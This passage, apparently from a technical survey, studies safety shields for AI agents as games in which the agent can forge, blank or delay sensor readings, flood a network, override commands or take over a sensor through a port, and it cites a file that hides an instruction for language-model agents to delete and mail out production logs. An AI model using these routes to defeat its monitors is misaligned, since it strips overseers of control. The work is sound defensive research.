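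Now suppose the agent has an unfiltered influence only at level 3. A maintenance port on the sensor opens whenever the level is 3, and the agent can use it to take permanent control of the readings without going through the shield. Even if the shield starts from a correct reading of 3, it can safely close the valve only twice. After that, the level may be 1, 2 or 3, and the tank is in the same situation as after a calibration. Level 3 is therefore no longer winning. Working backwards, the algorithm then forbids "open" at level 2, because that action could raise the level to 3.

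| Level, with an accurate sensor | Original game | Enlarged game | Enlarged game with the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open | open |
| 2 | open, close, calibrate | open, close | close |
| 3 | close | close | not winning |

With the port, the shield is safe if the tank starts at level 1 or 2. The shield can't close the port, so it keeps the water below the level at which the port opens. The same kind of planning stopped the 100-litre tank's valve from opening above 93 litres. The algorithm avoids states in which the agent could take over the sensor in the same way that it avoids states in which the tank could overflow.

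If the port were open at every level, there would be no level with a closed port to retreat to. After at most two safe commands without a reliable reading, the level could be 1, 2 or 3, so no state would be winning.

Engineers can often avoid the problem of hidden levels by adding "the sensor is accurate" to the safety property. Every state with a forgeable sensor then counts as unsafe, and an ordinary safety game with full observation is enough, provided the sensor starts out accurate. This method is sound because a shield that wins the game never has to act on a false reading. It gives the same three columns for the tank, but can be stricter than necessary in other systems. For example, if the tank had a stopcock that held the level constant, the shield could allow a calibration at level 2 and keep the tank safe by leaving the stopcock shut forever afterwards, though the agent could do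 nothing more with the tank.

The same method works for filtered influences on the memory and the actuator, such as a command to update the shield's software or switch the valve to manual control. Software agents are a natural place to try it. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) shields agents in a file-system sandbox. The shield's abstract state records whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write there, has confirmation, and has issued a destructive call. In one test, a file contained a hidden instruction for language models to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7%. The shield prevented all the violations by blocking only the 39 injected deletions. Another such variable could record whether the agent can write to the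 shield's own configuration files, and the shield could then block the command that grants this access.

### The nearest published games

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no paper that includes a shield's sensors, memory and actuators in the game and treats the filtered agent as the attacker, though one may exist elsewhere. Several papers each deal with one of these parts.

*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a filter for a drone whose sensors may be under attack. The filter considers every plausible state of the drone and looks for a command that satisfies the safety condition in all of them. The guarantee assumes that such a command always exists but, according to the paper, no control can remove the risk under some attacks. In those cases, the filter used in the experiments orders the drone to stop moving, which isn't an option for the five-level tank.

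For memory, *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest work. Its game state $z = (x, b)$ combines the physical positions $x$ of a robot and another agent with the robot's belief $b$ about that agent, such as whether someone crossing the road is a pedestrian or riding a Segway. Failure depends only on the physical positions, just as safety in the enlarged game depends only on the true level. The other agent may act deceptively to keep the robot uncertain and then exploit that uncertainty. It can change $b$ only by giving the robot something to observe, because a fixed learning rule updates $b$.

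Hu and colleagues assume that the other agent never acts in a way that could only be explained by a type the robot considers less likely than a set threshold. In 1,000 simulated crossings with a threshold of 20%, their policy had no failures and took 4.73 seconds on average, compared with 6.27 seconds for a policy that ignored learning and prepared for everything. When the simulated person could also act like a type the robot considered only 5% likely, their policy failed in 3.3% of the trials, while the slower one still had no failures. The guarantee therefore no longer holds if an attacker can move the robot's belief outside the modelled limits, much as a shield's guarantee no longer holds after a sensor reading that its model treats as impossible.

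*Graph-Based Controller Synthesis for Safety-Constrained, Resilient Systems* (2018) addresses actuators, using a controller that has lost authority over some components, such as part of a vehicle. A safe policy is a winning strategy in a turn-based safety game against those components. In *A Game of Pawns* (2023), control over positions in the game can pass from one player to the other during play. In its application to shielding, the shield takes control from the agent at most $k$ times, which is the reverse of the present problem, where the agent can affect the shield.

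*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a similar state space, pairing an environment with a monitor and letting the agent's actions change both. But its monitor determines whether the agent observes its reward, and the aim is for the agent to learn well even when it can't always see that reward. Recent theory on guardrails for language-model agents concentrates on weaknesses other than the integrity of the monitor. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) names four assumptions of classical enforcement theory that are harder to meet with such agents: reliable judgements about whether a policy applies, reversible effects, bounded data, and proposals that untrusted content can't steer.

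### What a win proves

If the starting state is winning in the enlarged game and the real system behaves as the enlarged model allows, the true level stays between 1 and 3 whatever the agent does, even if it makes the best possible use of every influence in the model. The proof still depends on premises, though they are weaker or broader than the original ones.

| Original premise | Premise in the enlarged game |
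|---|---|
| The abstraction covers everything the plant does | It also covers everything that can happen to the sensor, memory and actuator |
| The shield receives the true label | It receives a reading that the sensor's condition permits |
| Only the shield's transition function changes its state | Other changes can occur, but only those in $O$ |
| The plant executes the shield's action | It does so unless the actuator's condition permits an override |
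| Reading and correction happen within the step | Unchanged |

Most of the difficulty now lies in building the abstraction, because an engineer must list every route by which the agent can affect the shield. Solving the game won't reveal a missing route, which would have the same effect as the unmodelled second pipe. The list is also harder to check than a model of water flow, because measurements can show how fast a tank fills but not that a capable agent has no other way to reach a sensor.

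The shield must also meet the practical requirements of ordinary safety filters. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the system can carry out, and a fallback for when its calculation fails. Winning the game establishes only that a safe command exists at each step if the model's assumptions about timing and observation hold.

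Some papers state the separation between agent and shield as an assumption. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves that a system with a language model stays within its safety rules, assuming that the model can neither read nor write to the monitor and that every action passes through it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) includes the agent's input terminal in the model of its environment, but also requires that a forced change in the terminal's signals affect the rest of the environment only through the agent's actions. The enlarged game can replace part of such an assumption with a proven result, as it did for "calibrate", where the shield itself keeps the sensor accurate. Part of the assumption must remain, because some component has to execute the new strategy, and in the game the agent can't affect that component.

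## Readings that are missing, late or incomplete

In the enlarged game, the shield receives a reading, but safety depends on the true level. Even without forgery, the reading may not determine that level, because the sensor may report only a range, or its report may arrive late or not at all. Any report that arrives is still true, so the shield can compute which levels are possible and look for a command that is safe at all of them. Games with imperfect information are the standard theory for this problem.

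### Playing on belief sets

*Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) studies games in which the first player picks a command and the second player picks the next state from those the command allows. The first player sees only an observation $o$, which stands for a set $\gamma(o)$ of states that look alike. Its strategy must therefore give the same command after any two histories with the same commands and observations.

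The first player can still keep track of its belief set $K$. After a command $\sigma$ and an observation $o$, the new belief set is

$$K' = \mathrm{Post}_\sigma(K) \cap \gamma(o),$$

where $\mathrm{Post}_\sigma(K)$ contains every state that $\sigma$ can lead to from some state in $K$. The player predicts where the plant may be, then strikes out what the observation excludes.

The player always knows its own belief set, so a game played on belief sets has perfect information and the usual backward computation solves it. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the first player has a strategy that always wins the original game exactly when it has one in the game on belief sets. Given a winning strategy on belief sets, the player can win the original game by computing its belief set during play and following that strategy. The converse holds because every state in a belief set is the end of some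 real play with the same history, so a losing play on belief sets always corresponds to a real losing play. John Reif introduced the construction for safety games in 1984, and the 2007 paper extends it to a much wider class of objectives.

In the worst case, the new game is exponentially larger than the old one, because a game with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of states. When the input lists the game graph explicitly, reachability games are Ptime-complete with perfect information and Exptime-complete with imperfect information, a result that Chatterjee and colleagues credit to Reif. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an Exptime-complete problem. Their paper also gives Exptime as an upper bound for parity games, which can express safety, so the bound applies to safety games too.

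An algorithm can often avoid listing all the sets. A player that can win with one belief set can also win with any non-empty subset of it, because a smaller set only gives the player more information. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues therefore stores only the largest winning sets.

Unlike in an ordinary safety game, the shield needs memory when readings are missing, late or incomplete, and sometimes neither player has a strategy that wins every play. Choosing commands at random helps with some objectives but not with safety, where a player can win with probability 1 only if it has a strategy that wins every play.

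The basic definition assigns exactly one observation to each state, so it needs a small adjustment for missing readings, which can occur at any tank level. Chatterjee and colleagues allow observations to overlap by letting the second player choose the observation together with the next state. They also require the objective to depend only on what the player observes, but a tank with a covered sensor may overflow without any reading that shows it. For safety, the shield can count a belief set as lost if it contains an unsafe state. This rule rejects exactly the strategies that can fail, because each state in the set is reached by some real play with the same history.

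### A tank with a cover on the sensor

Suppose the agent can add "cover" to any valve command, which blanks only the next reading. The shield knows that the reading is missing. (A cover that froze the display at its last value would amount to a forgery.) The results below don't come from a published source, but the table is enough to check them.

| Belief set | "Open" can lead to | "Close" can lead to | Safe valve commands | Can the shield allow "cover"? |
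|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | open | yes |
| {2} | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | open, close | yes |
| {3} | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | close | yes |
| {1, 2} | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | open | no |
| {2, 3} | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | close | no |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | none | – |

If the shield gets an exact reading of 2 and the agent then opens the valve and covers the sensor, the belief set becomes {2, 3}, and the shield can still close the valve safely. If the next reading arrives, it gives the exact level again. If it is missing too, the belief set becomes {1, 2, 3}, where neither command is safe. The same happens after exact readings of 1 and 3, so the shield always has a safe command after one missing reading, but never after two in a row.

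If covering is a filtered influence, the shield allows it only right after an exact reading. All three safe levels stay winning. The five levels have 31 non-empty subsets, and only those in the first five rows of the table are winning. The algorithm needs to store only {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

The shield has to get this answer by considering the possible levels together, not by looking up each one separately. "Open and cover" is acceptable after a reading of 1 and after a reading of 2, but not when the level may be either, because the next belief set would then be {1, 2, 3}.

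If covering is unfiltered and unlimited, no state is winning, for the same reason as with a maintenance port that is open at every level. Once the belief set is {1, 2, 3}, tossing a fair coin between "open" and "close" doesn't guarantee safety, because at level 3 it opens the valve half the time, and the level may then rise to 4. The stopcock described earlier would guarantee safety, because holding the level constant is safe without any reading.

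Suppose the agent can still use the cover without permission, but a spring reopens it for at least one reading after each use. Then two readings are never missing in a row, and all three levels are winning again, even if the agent blanks half of all the readings. The result for this tank depends on how many readings can be missing in a row, and the average rate of missing readings is a poor guide to that number.

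A missing reading can even be informative. If the agent could blank a reading only when the level was 3, a missing reading would mean that the level was 3, and the shield would close the valve. If the agent instead gained lasting control of the cover at level 3, that would be as dangerous as the maintenance port was.

### Shields for partly observable plants

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) brought belief sets into shielding for deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their plant is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a Markov decision process whose state $s$ is hidden and emits an observation $z$ with probability $O(z \mid s)$. Finding the policy with the highest expected reward in a POMDP is undecidable in general, even when the whole model is known. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is easier,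 but still EXPTIME-complete.

It is easier because the exact probabilities don't matter. Two beliefs that assign different probabilities to the same set of states are either both winning or both losing, a result that Carr and colleagues take from earlier work. Their shield therefore consists of an estimator that updates the belief set after each action and observation, and a table $\nu$ that gives the allowed actions for each belief set. For a winning belief set $B$, the table may contain an action only if every observation that could follow leads to a winning belief set.

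A shield that only enforces avoidance can end up blocking every action. Carr and colleagues therefore compute shields for "reach-avoid" specifications, which also demand that the agent reach a goal state with probability 1. For avoidance alone, the model must contain all of the real plant's transitions and may contain extra ones, but for reach-avoid specifications it must match them exactly. Knowing where the plant may be doesn't show which actions lead to trouble later, and in their experiments agents with access to the estimator but no shield still made unsafe choices. An unshielded agent sometimes did so even after training.

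The model's transition probabilities may be wrong, but the theorems assume that its observation function matches the real plant's. An agent would break that assumption if it covered a sensor in a way the model left out. An engineer can restore the assumption by adding the cover to the state, so that $O(z \mid s)$ becomes $O(z \mid s, c)$, where $c$ records whether the sensor is covered. Covering the sensor is then an ordinary action that changes the state, and the construction applies unchanged.

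Belief sets soon require a lot of computation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the plant into smaller models, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and synthesizes a shield for each. Each model also includes the states just outside its border, which cannot be left once entered. At run time, each shield checks only the part of the belief set inside its region, and the agent may take an action only if every shield allows it.

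| Task | States, whole model | Time, one shield | States, small model | Time, composed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

In the Obstacle tasks, an agent crosses a maze of traps without seeing its own position. In Evade it escapes from a faster robot, and in Intercept it has to catch one. The paper claims a gain of two orders of magnitude in environment size, but its published state counts show a smaller gain. The largest model for which a single shield finished has 10,368 states, and the largest model of stated size for which the composed shield finished has 49,235. The composed shield also finished for a bigger version of Evade, but the computation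 for the whole model timed out before giving its size.

Unshielded agents committed an average of 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with either kind of shield committed none. The composed shields made learning somewhat harder, with 75% of runs succeeding during training compared with 90% for the single shield. After training, both reached 95%.

The theorem behind the composed shield guarantees that no permitted run reaches an unsafe state, but it doesn't guarantee that a permitted action always remains. Suppose the covered tank is split into a low part (levels 0 and 1), a middle part (level 2) and a high part (levels 3 and 4). When the belief set is {1, 2}, the low shield requires "open" but allows the agent to cover the sensor, because level 2 is outside its region and counts as safe. The middle shield allows everything. So the agent may open the valve and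 cover the sensor. The belief set then becomes {1, 2, 3}, and no command is permitted, because the low shield requires "open" and the high shield requires "close". A robot that can wait may tolerate this, but a tank can't, because its valve is always in some position.

### Readings that arrive late

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* addresses late readings by assuming a worst-case delay of $\delta$ steps. The shield's strategy for evaluating the next action is a function of the last known state, from $\delta$ steps ago, and a queue of the $\delta$ actions taken since.

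Turning the game with delay directly into an ordinary game makes the game graph grow exponentially with the delay. The algorithm therefore first solves the game without delay, discards the losing states, and repeats this on the remaining states, increasing the delay by one step each time. It can discard states permanently because a state that is losing with a short delay is also losing with a longer one. The worst case is still of order $|S|^\delta$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\delta$ is the delay.

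For the five-level tank, a delay of one step is barely tolerable. After a reading of 2 and an "open", the level is 2 or 3, so the shield must close the valve. In an earlier example, a shield without a queue opened it again and flooded the tank. However, the belief set is now always {1, 2} or {2, 3}, so only one command is ever safe, and the agent cannot influence how the valve moves. With a delay of two steps, the belief set is {1, 2, 3} from the third command on, and no level is winning.

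The paper tests its shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driver. In one scenario two cars approach an uncontrolled crossing, and each step of delay is half a second. Synthesis took 13 seconds for a delay of one step, 48 for two and 167 for three. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier and more often, because it had to allow for everything the other car might have done during the delay. None of the tests ended in a collision.

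In the second scenario, which involves pedestrians, the run occasionally entered states in which the shield had no safe action. The paper attributes this to discretization errors. The car never violated the specification, but the proof did not apply at those moments.

A grid world where a robot collects treasure while a child chases it shows what the agent loses. The shield replaces an unsafe action with one that leads, on average, to "robust" states, which are many steps from danger.

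| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions by the shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

These are averages over 100 plays of 2,000 steps each. The shield can instead prefer states with high "controllability", the longest delay at which a state is still winning. This gave similar results because the two rules usually chose the same action, though in principle they can differ widely. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) constructs a game with a state that is a fixed distance from danger but has arbitrarily high controllability.

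The analysis above assumes that $\delta$ depends only on the equipment. But an agent that shares a network with the sensor may be able to increase $\delta$ by sending a flood of messages. For the tank, if the channel is already one step late, one more step of delay leaves no winning state.

### Random faults and faults caused by the agent

Observations can be poor for three different reasons, and each calls for a different model.

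In the first case, the observation function is fixed, so the plant's state alone determines which readings are possible. For example, a camera produces poor images in fog. The agent can still cause poor readings by driving into fog, but only through actions that the shield checks. Belief sets handle this case completely.

In the second case, a sensor loses readings at random, at a rate independent of the agent. Belief sets remain sound, but they treat any fault with a positive probability as possible at every step. For the tank, the winning region is then empty even if the sensor loses only one reading in a million. Such results are why Könighofer and colleagues write that assuming "sensors always fail" is too pessimistic to be useful. They consider leaving faults out of the model overly optimistic, and giving sensors and actuators a fault probability the realistic middle way. Their probabilistic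 shield applies the same test as that of Scarbro and colleagues, with a risk threshold $\varepsilon$ over the next $h$ steps.

For random faults this works well. Suppose the tank's sensor loses each reading independently with probability 1%, and count any two missing readings in a row as a failure. A run of 100 readings has 99 neighbouring pairs, and both readings in a pair are missing with probability 0.0001, so the probability of a failure is at most 0.99%, which an engineer might well accept.

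The third case is an agent that causes the faults, and here the calculation fails. An agent that covers two neighbouring readings out of every 200 produces the same fault rate of 1%, yet it leaves the shield without a safe command every time. The rate is right and the independence is wrong. Nor would a better estimate of the rate help. A shield's guarantee has to hold for every policy $\pi$ the agent might follow, so the relevant number is

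$$\sup_\pi \; \mathrm{Pr}^\pi(\text{next reading missing} \mid \text{history}),$$

the highest probability that any policy can bring about. If the agent can cover the sensor at will, this is 1, however rarely it did so while someone was collecting data. A learning agent changes its policy all the time, so even an accurate record of last week's faults describes a different policy from today's.

Belief sets don't have this weakness, because they record only whether a reading can be missing. The avoidance guarantee therefore holds whether a fault is random or deliberate. But in a reach-avoid specification, the proof that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 relies on events of positive probability eventually happening, such as a clear reading after a run of blanks. An agent with unfiltered control of the cover can prevent that reading from ever occurring.

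Random faults can also combine with covering that the shield has approved. Take the sensor that loses 1% of its readings, and suppose the shield lets the agent cover it right after an exact reading. The tank can't survive two missing readings in a row, so a random fault at the step after a cover causes a failure. The risk from one cover over the following 100 steps is below 2%, with 1% from the next reading and less than 1% from later pairs of consecutive random faults. A probabilistic shield with $\varepsilon$ = 2% and $h$ = 100 would approve this cover, and would approve the next one too. If the agent covers every second reading, the probability of at least one failure over 100 readings, 50 of them covered, is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39.5%.

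Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an example. One action carries a 10% risk of disaster, and the specification allows a total risk of 10% over four steps. Their shield permits the action at every step, because the agent could always behave safely from then on. An agent that takes it four times runs a risk of about 34%. They accept this because the alternative, subtracting the risk already taken from the risk still allowed, tends to be conservative and hard to compute. That compromise looks much worse when the agent may be working against the shield.

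A sound model separates faults that the agent can influence from those it cannot. It assigns probabilities only to faults the agent cannot influence, preferably using a rate measured while the agent had no access to the equipment. If the agent can cover a sensor, the model treats this under the earlier rule for filtered and unfiltered influences and includes the cover's actual mechanical limits.

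## Readings the agent can forge and commands it can override

When readings are only missing or late, every reading that reaches the shield is still true. If the agent can forge readings, the shield may receive a false one that fits its model perfectly. Researchers in supervisory control, a branch of control theory, have worked out when a controller can stay safe under such attacks, and have also studied attackers who override the controller's commands.

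### Supervisory control

Supervisory control theory describes a plant by the events it can produce, such as "the valve opens" or "the level reaches 3". A run is a string of events, and the set of all strings the plant can produce is its *language*, $L$. The specification is a smaller set $K$ of permitted strings. A *supervisor* is the theory's counterpart of a preemptive shield. After each event it observes, it issues a list of the events allowed next, and the plant performs one of them.

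A supervisor can disable *controllable* events, such as opening a valve, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a pipe bursting. It detects only *observable* events. The specification $K$ is the set of permitted strings of events. $K$ is controllable if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted string into a forbidden one. $K$ is observable if, whenever two permitted strings contain the same observable events in the same order, no event is permitted after one and forbidden after the other. A supervisor that produces exactly the strings in $K$ exists if and only if $K$ is controllable and observable.

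A supervisor may disable every controllable event, which can leave the plant waiting, but the tank's shield always has to allow "open" or "close" because the valve is always in some position.

### Observability under attack

Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha (2016), in *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks*, model an attack as a function $A$ that maps the string of observations the plant produced to the set of all strings the supervisor might receive after the attacker inserts, removes or replaces symbols. The supervisor receives one of these strings, and the designer has to allow for all of them. Designers often don't know which sensors an attacker has reached, so they work with a list $\mathcal{A}$ of possible attacks. The attacker uses one attack from the list for the whole run, and the supervisor doesn't know which.

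Let $P$ be the map that erases unobservable events from a string. The specification is *observable under attack* if, for all permitted strings $w$ and $w'$ and all attacks $A$ and $A'$ on the list,

$$A(P(w)) \cap A'(P(w')) \neq \emptyset \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{no event } \sigma \text{ has } w\sigma \in K \text{ and } w'\sigma \in L \setminus K.$$

If two permitted strings can lead to the same report, any event permitted after one must also be permitted after the other, even if different attacks produced the report. Wakaiki and colleagues prove that a supervisor can enforce $K$ under every attack on the list exactly when $K$ is controllable in the ordinary sense and observable under attack. Enforcing $K$ here means that the attacker can neither push the plant out of $K$ nor prevent it from producing any string in $K$.

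The condition is necessary because the supervisor must respond to a report $y$ in the same way whichever string produced it. Suppose $y$ could come from either $w$ or $w'$, and $\sigma$ is permitted after $w$ but forbidden after $w'$. If the supervisor enables $\sigma$, the plant can leave $K$ after $w'$. If it disables $\sigma$, the attacker can prevent the permitted string $w\sigma$.

For the other direction, Wakaiki and colleagues give the supervisor explicitly. With $\Sigma_u$ and $\Sigma_c$ as the sets of uncontrollable and controllable events, it responds to a report $y$ with the list

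$$f(y) = \Sigma_u \cup \{\sigma \in \Sigma_c : y \in A(P(w)) \text{ and } w\sigma \in K \text{ for some } w \in K,\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}.$$

The proof is by induction on the length of the run, much like the proof for shields. If the run so far is a permitted string $w'$ and the supervisor enables a controllable event $\sigma$, then some permitted string $w$ could have caused the same report, and $w\sigma$ is permitted. Observability under attack then implies that $w'\sigma$ is not forbidden. Uncontrollable events can't break the specification, because $K$ is controllable. The supervisor also enables every permitted event, because the true string is always among those that could have caused the report.

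### Two attacks that are harmless separately

In an example from Wakaiki and colleagues, a plant cycles through the events $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$. It can also skip $b$ and go straight from $a$ to $c$, which the specification forbids. The supervisor can't observe $c$ but can disable it, so it has to disable $c$ after $a$ and enable it after $b$.

One attack renames events. It can report $a$ as $b$, and $d$ as $a$. The supervisor can defeat it by counting, because each lap has three observable events and the attack doesn't change that number. The supervisor disables $c$ after the first event of a lap and enables it after the second. Counting works even if the attacker can give every observable event any name.

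A second attack erases every $d$ and leaves the other events unchanged. Counting now fails, but the reported event names are still accurate, so the supervisor can disable $c$ whenever the last reported event was $a$ and enable it whenever the last was $b$.

No supervisor can enforce the specification without knowing which of the two attacks it faces, because the report $abab$ can arise under either. If the attacker is changing names, four observable events have happened, the last was $a$, and the supervisor must disable $c$. If the attacker is erasing $d$, five have happened, the last was $b$, and the supervisor must enable $c$.

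A supervisor that only has to ensure safety could disable $c$ whenever it can't tell whether $c$ is safe. The plant might then wait forever after $b$, but it would never take the shortcut. The tank can't wait, so if its shield can't distinguish two levels that need opposite commands, either command leads to a violation at one of them.

Assuming that the attacker sticks to one attack is also optimistic, because a learning agent with access to several sensors may switch methods from one step to the next. To cover this case, an engineer has to include every mixture of methods in a single attack function, which enlarges the sets of possible reports and makes the condition harder to meet.

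### Not knowing which sensor to distrust

Wakaiki and colleagues also consider attackers who control one sensor completely and can insert or remove its reports. If the supervisor doesn't know which sensor that is, the specification is observable under attack exactly when it remains observable, in the ordinary sense, no matter which two suspect sensors are removed. When the reports of two sensors conflict, either could be forged, so the supervisor can't rely on either sensor.

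Suppose the tank has two level sensors and the agent forges the reading of one. The shield may then receive readings of 1 and 3. The true level could be either, and neither valve command is safe at both. With three sensors and only one forged, the two accurate readings always agree, so the shield can go by the majority. The tank results in this section don't come from a published source, but each takes only a few lines to check.

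The ordinary test for observability takes time polynomial in the sizes of the plant and the specification. Testing for observability under such attacks multiplies that time by the square of the number of attacks on the list.

### A tank with shifted readings

Small forgeries can be enough to defeat a shield. An attacker who can shift each reading of the five-level tank by at most one can report 2 at every step, because all three safe levels are within one of 2. The readings then give the shield no information, so no level is winning, just as when the agent could cover the sensor without limit.

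One extra safe level would solve the problem. In a tank where levels 1 to 4 are safe and level 5 is an overflow, the shield can open the valve when the reading is 2 or less and close it when the reading is 3 or more. It then never opens the valve above level 3 or closes it below level 2. In general, a tank can withstand shifts in the reading of up to $s$ levels at every step if and only if it has at least $2s + 2$ safe levels. With only $2s + 1$, the attacker can report the middle level forever.

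If the tank can't be wider, a single protected bit is enough. The engineer can install a float switch that indicates only whether the level is at least 2, and wire it directly to the shield, out of the attacker's reach.

| Float switch | Possible levels | Command | Levels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 2, 3 | close | 1, 2, 3 |
| Below 2 | 1 | open | 1, 2 |

This rule is safe from every safe level, and because it ignores the other sensor, even unlimited forgery of that sensor's readings can't defeat it. However, it restricts the agent to one command at a time. A shield that also stored its own past commands could sometimes allow both commands. For example, if the switch has just changed from "below 2" to "at least 2", the level must be exactly 2.

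A shield without memory needs a bit that separates levels where opening the valve is safe from levels where closing it is safe. "At least 2" does this, and "at least 3" would too, with the shield opening the valve at levels 1 and 2. A switch that showed only whether the level was exactly 2 would not work, because the shield couldn't tell 1 from 3, which need opposite commands. A shield that remembered its own commands could tell them apart, but only if it had started from a known level.

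### Attackers who edit the stream of events

*Synthesis of Supervisors Robust Against Sensor Deception Attacks* (Meira-Góes, Lafortune and Marchand, 2020) describes an attacker that controls the channel between the plant and the supervisor. The attacker sees every observable event and can pass on or delete any event in a fixed *compromised* set. Events outside the set always get through. The attacker can also insert any string of compromised events, either before the first event or after any event. An *edit function* gives the attacker's options, based on the edited string so far and the newest event.

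Engineers who know something about the attacker, for instance that it can delete only one reading, can build that knowledge into the edit function. If they know nothing, they assume an *all-out* attacker, which may try any insertion or deletion at any time. A supervisor that is safe against the all-out attacker is safe against every other attacker with the same compromised events.

The running example in the paper has four states and three events. The supervisor can observe and disable $a$ and $b$, but not $c$. The plant starts in state 1 and must never reach state 4. These are the transitions that matter:

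| State | $a$ leads to | $b$ leads to | $c$ leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 2 | not needed here | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | – |

Without an attacker, a supervisor can allow both $a$ and $b$ in state 1. After $b$, it allows only $b$, which returns the plant to state 1. After $a$, the plant may be in state 2 or, if $c$ has occurred unseen, in state 3, so the supervisor disables both $a$ and $b$.

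This supervisor fails if the attacker can edit $b$. The plant performs $b$ and moves to state 3, and the attacker deletes the report. The supervisor's list still includes $a$, which takes the plant to state 4.

Meira-Góes and colleagues build a game arena to find a supervisor that doesn't fail. One player is the supervisor, which chooses the list of enabled events. The other combines the plant and the attacker. Each position records the states the plant may be in, calculated from both the true events and the attacker's edits. A deletion changes those states but not the supervisor's list. An insertion leaves the plant where it is and prompts the supervisor to issue a new list. The supervisor ignores an inserted event that it has disabled, because the plant could not have performed it. The arena for the four-state plant has 26 positions.

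The supervisor can't observe the edits, so it often can't determine which position the game is in. Meira-Góes and colleagues therefore treat the arena as the plant in a second supervisory control problem, where the attacker's edits are unobservable events. They remove every position where the original plant may be in a critical state, then compute the largest behaviour a supervisor can enforce in what remains. The result contains every supervisor that is robust against the attacker. If it is empty, no robust supervisor exists.

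The example has two robust supervisors, and finding them doesn't require building the arena. The supervisor can't allow both $a$ and $b$ at the start, since a deleted $b$ would lead to the failure above. If it allows only $b$, the plant moves back and forth between states 1 and 3. The supervisor can't tell which of these states the plant is in, so it must never allow $a$. If it allows only $a$ at the start, the plant ends up in state 2 or 3, and the supervisor must disable both events from then on.

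Neither supervisor allows everything the other allows, so this plant has no single most permissive supervisor. Meira-Góes and colleagues suggest scoring supervisors by a reward that penalizes deadlocks, which selects the first because it lets the plant run forever, while the second halts it. For a tank, a supervisor that halts the plant wouldn't count as a solution.

The arena can be exponentially larger than the plant, and solving it can take time exponential in the size of the arena, so the method's worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of plant states.

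### Overridden commands

Forged readings mislead the supervisor, but an override defeats its decision even when that decision is correct. Supervisory control theory handles attackers who can always enable a certain event by moving that event from the controllable set to the uncontrollable one. The supervisor may still list the event as disabled, but the plant can perform it anyway.

Zheng, Shu and Lin (2022), in *Modeling and Control of Discrete Event Systems under Joint Sensor-Actuator Cyber Attacks*, write this as a condition on the specification. If $\Sigma_c^a$ contains the controllable events that the attacker can enable or disable, the specification must satisfy

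$$K(\Sigma_{u} \cup \Sigma_c^a) \cap L \subseteq K.$$

This is the ordinary definition of controllability with a larger set of uncontrollable events. In *Towards Bounded Synthesis of Resilient Supervisors Against Actuator Attacks* (Lin, Zhu and Su, 2019), the supervisor likewise treats every compromised controllable event as uncontrollable.

In this theory, an attacker who can only disable events cannot threaten safety, because a plant that does less than the supervisor allows still stays within a safe specification. The tank is different because if the agent can block "close", the valve stays open, which is the same as forcing "open".

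If the agent can force "open" whenever it likes, the tank has no winning level, because the water may rise at every step. Adding more safe levels would not help. If the number of overrides is limited, the result depends on how many safe levels the tank has. In the five-level tank, the shield can't guarantee safety against even one override. At level 3 it has to close the valve, and an override can raise the water to level 4. At level 1 it has to open the valve, and an override can lower the water to level 0. The shield would have to keep the water at level 2, but either command can move it to a neighbouring level.

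If levels 1 to 4 are safe and level 5 is an overflow, the shield can tolerate one override by keeping the level at 2 or 3.

| Level | Shield's command | Without an override | With an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | open | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | close | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | close | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |

A tank that starts at 2 or 3 stays there until the override, which can move it no further than 1 or 4. After that the agent has no overrides left, and the ordinary shield is enough. The shield doesn't need to detect the override, because its rule is the same before and after.

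Each additional override requires one more level of margin at each end, so $k$ overrides need at least $2k + 2$ safe levels. Readings shifted by $k$ levels need the same number, but the attacker can shift the readings at every step, whereas $k$ limits the overrides in the entire run. Spacing the overrides out doesn't help the shield. Closing the valve may leave the level unchanged, so the environment player can hold the water at level 4 until the next override. If the model guaranteed that the level moved in the intended direction within ten steps, the four-level rule could keep the water at a safe level despite any number of overrides more than ten steps apart.

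### Defending against both at once

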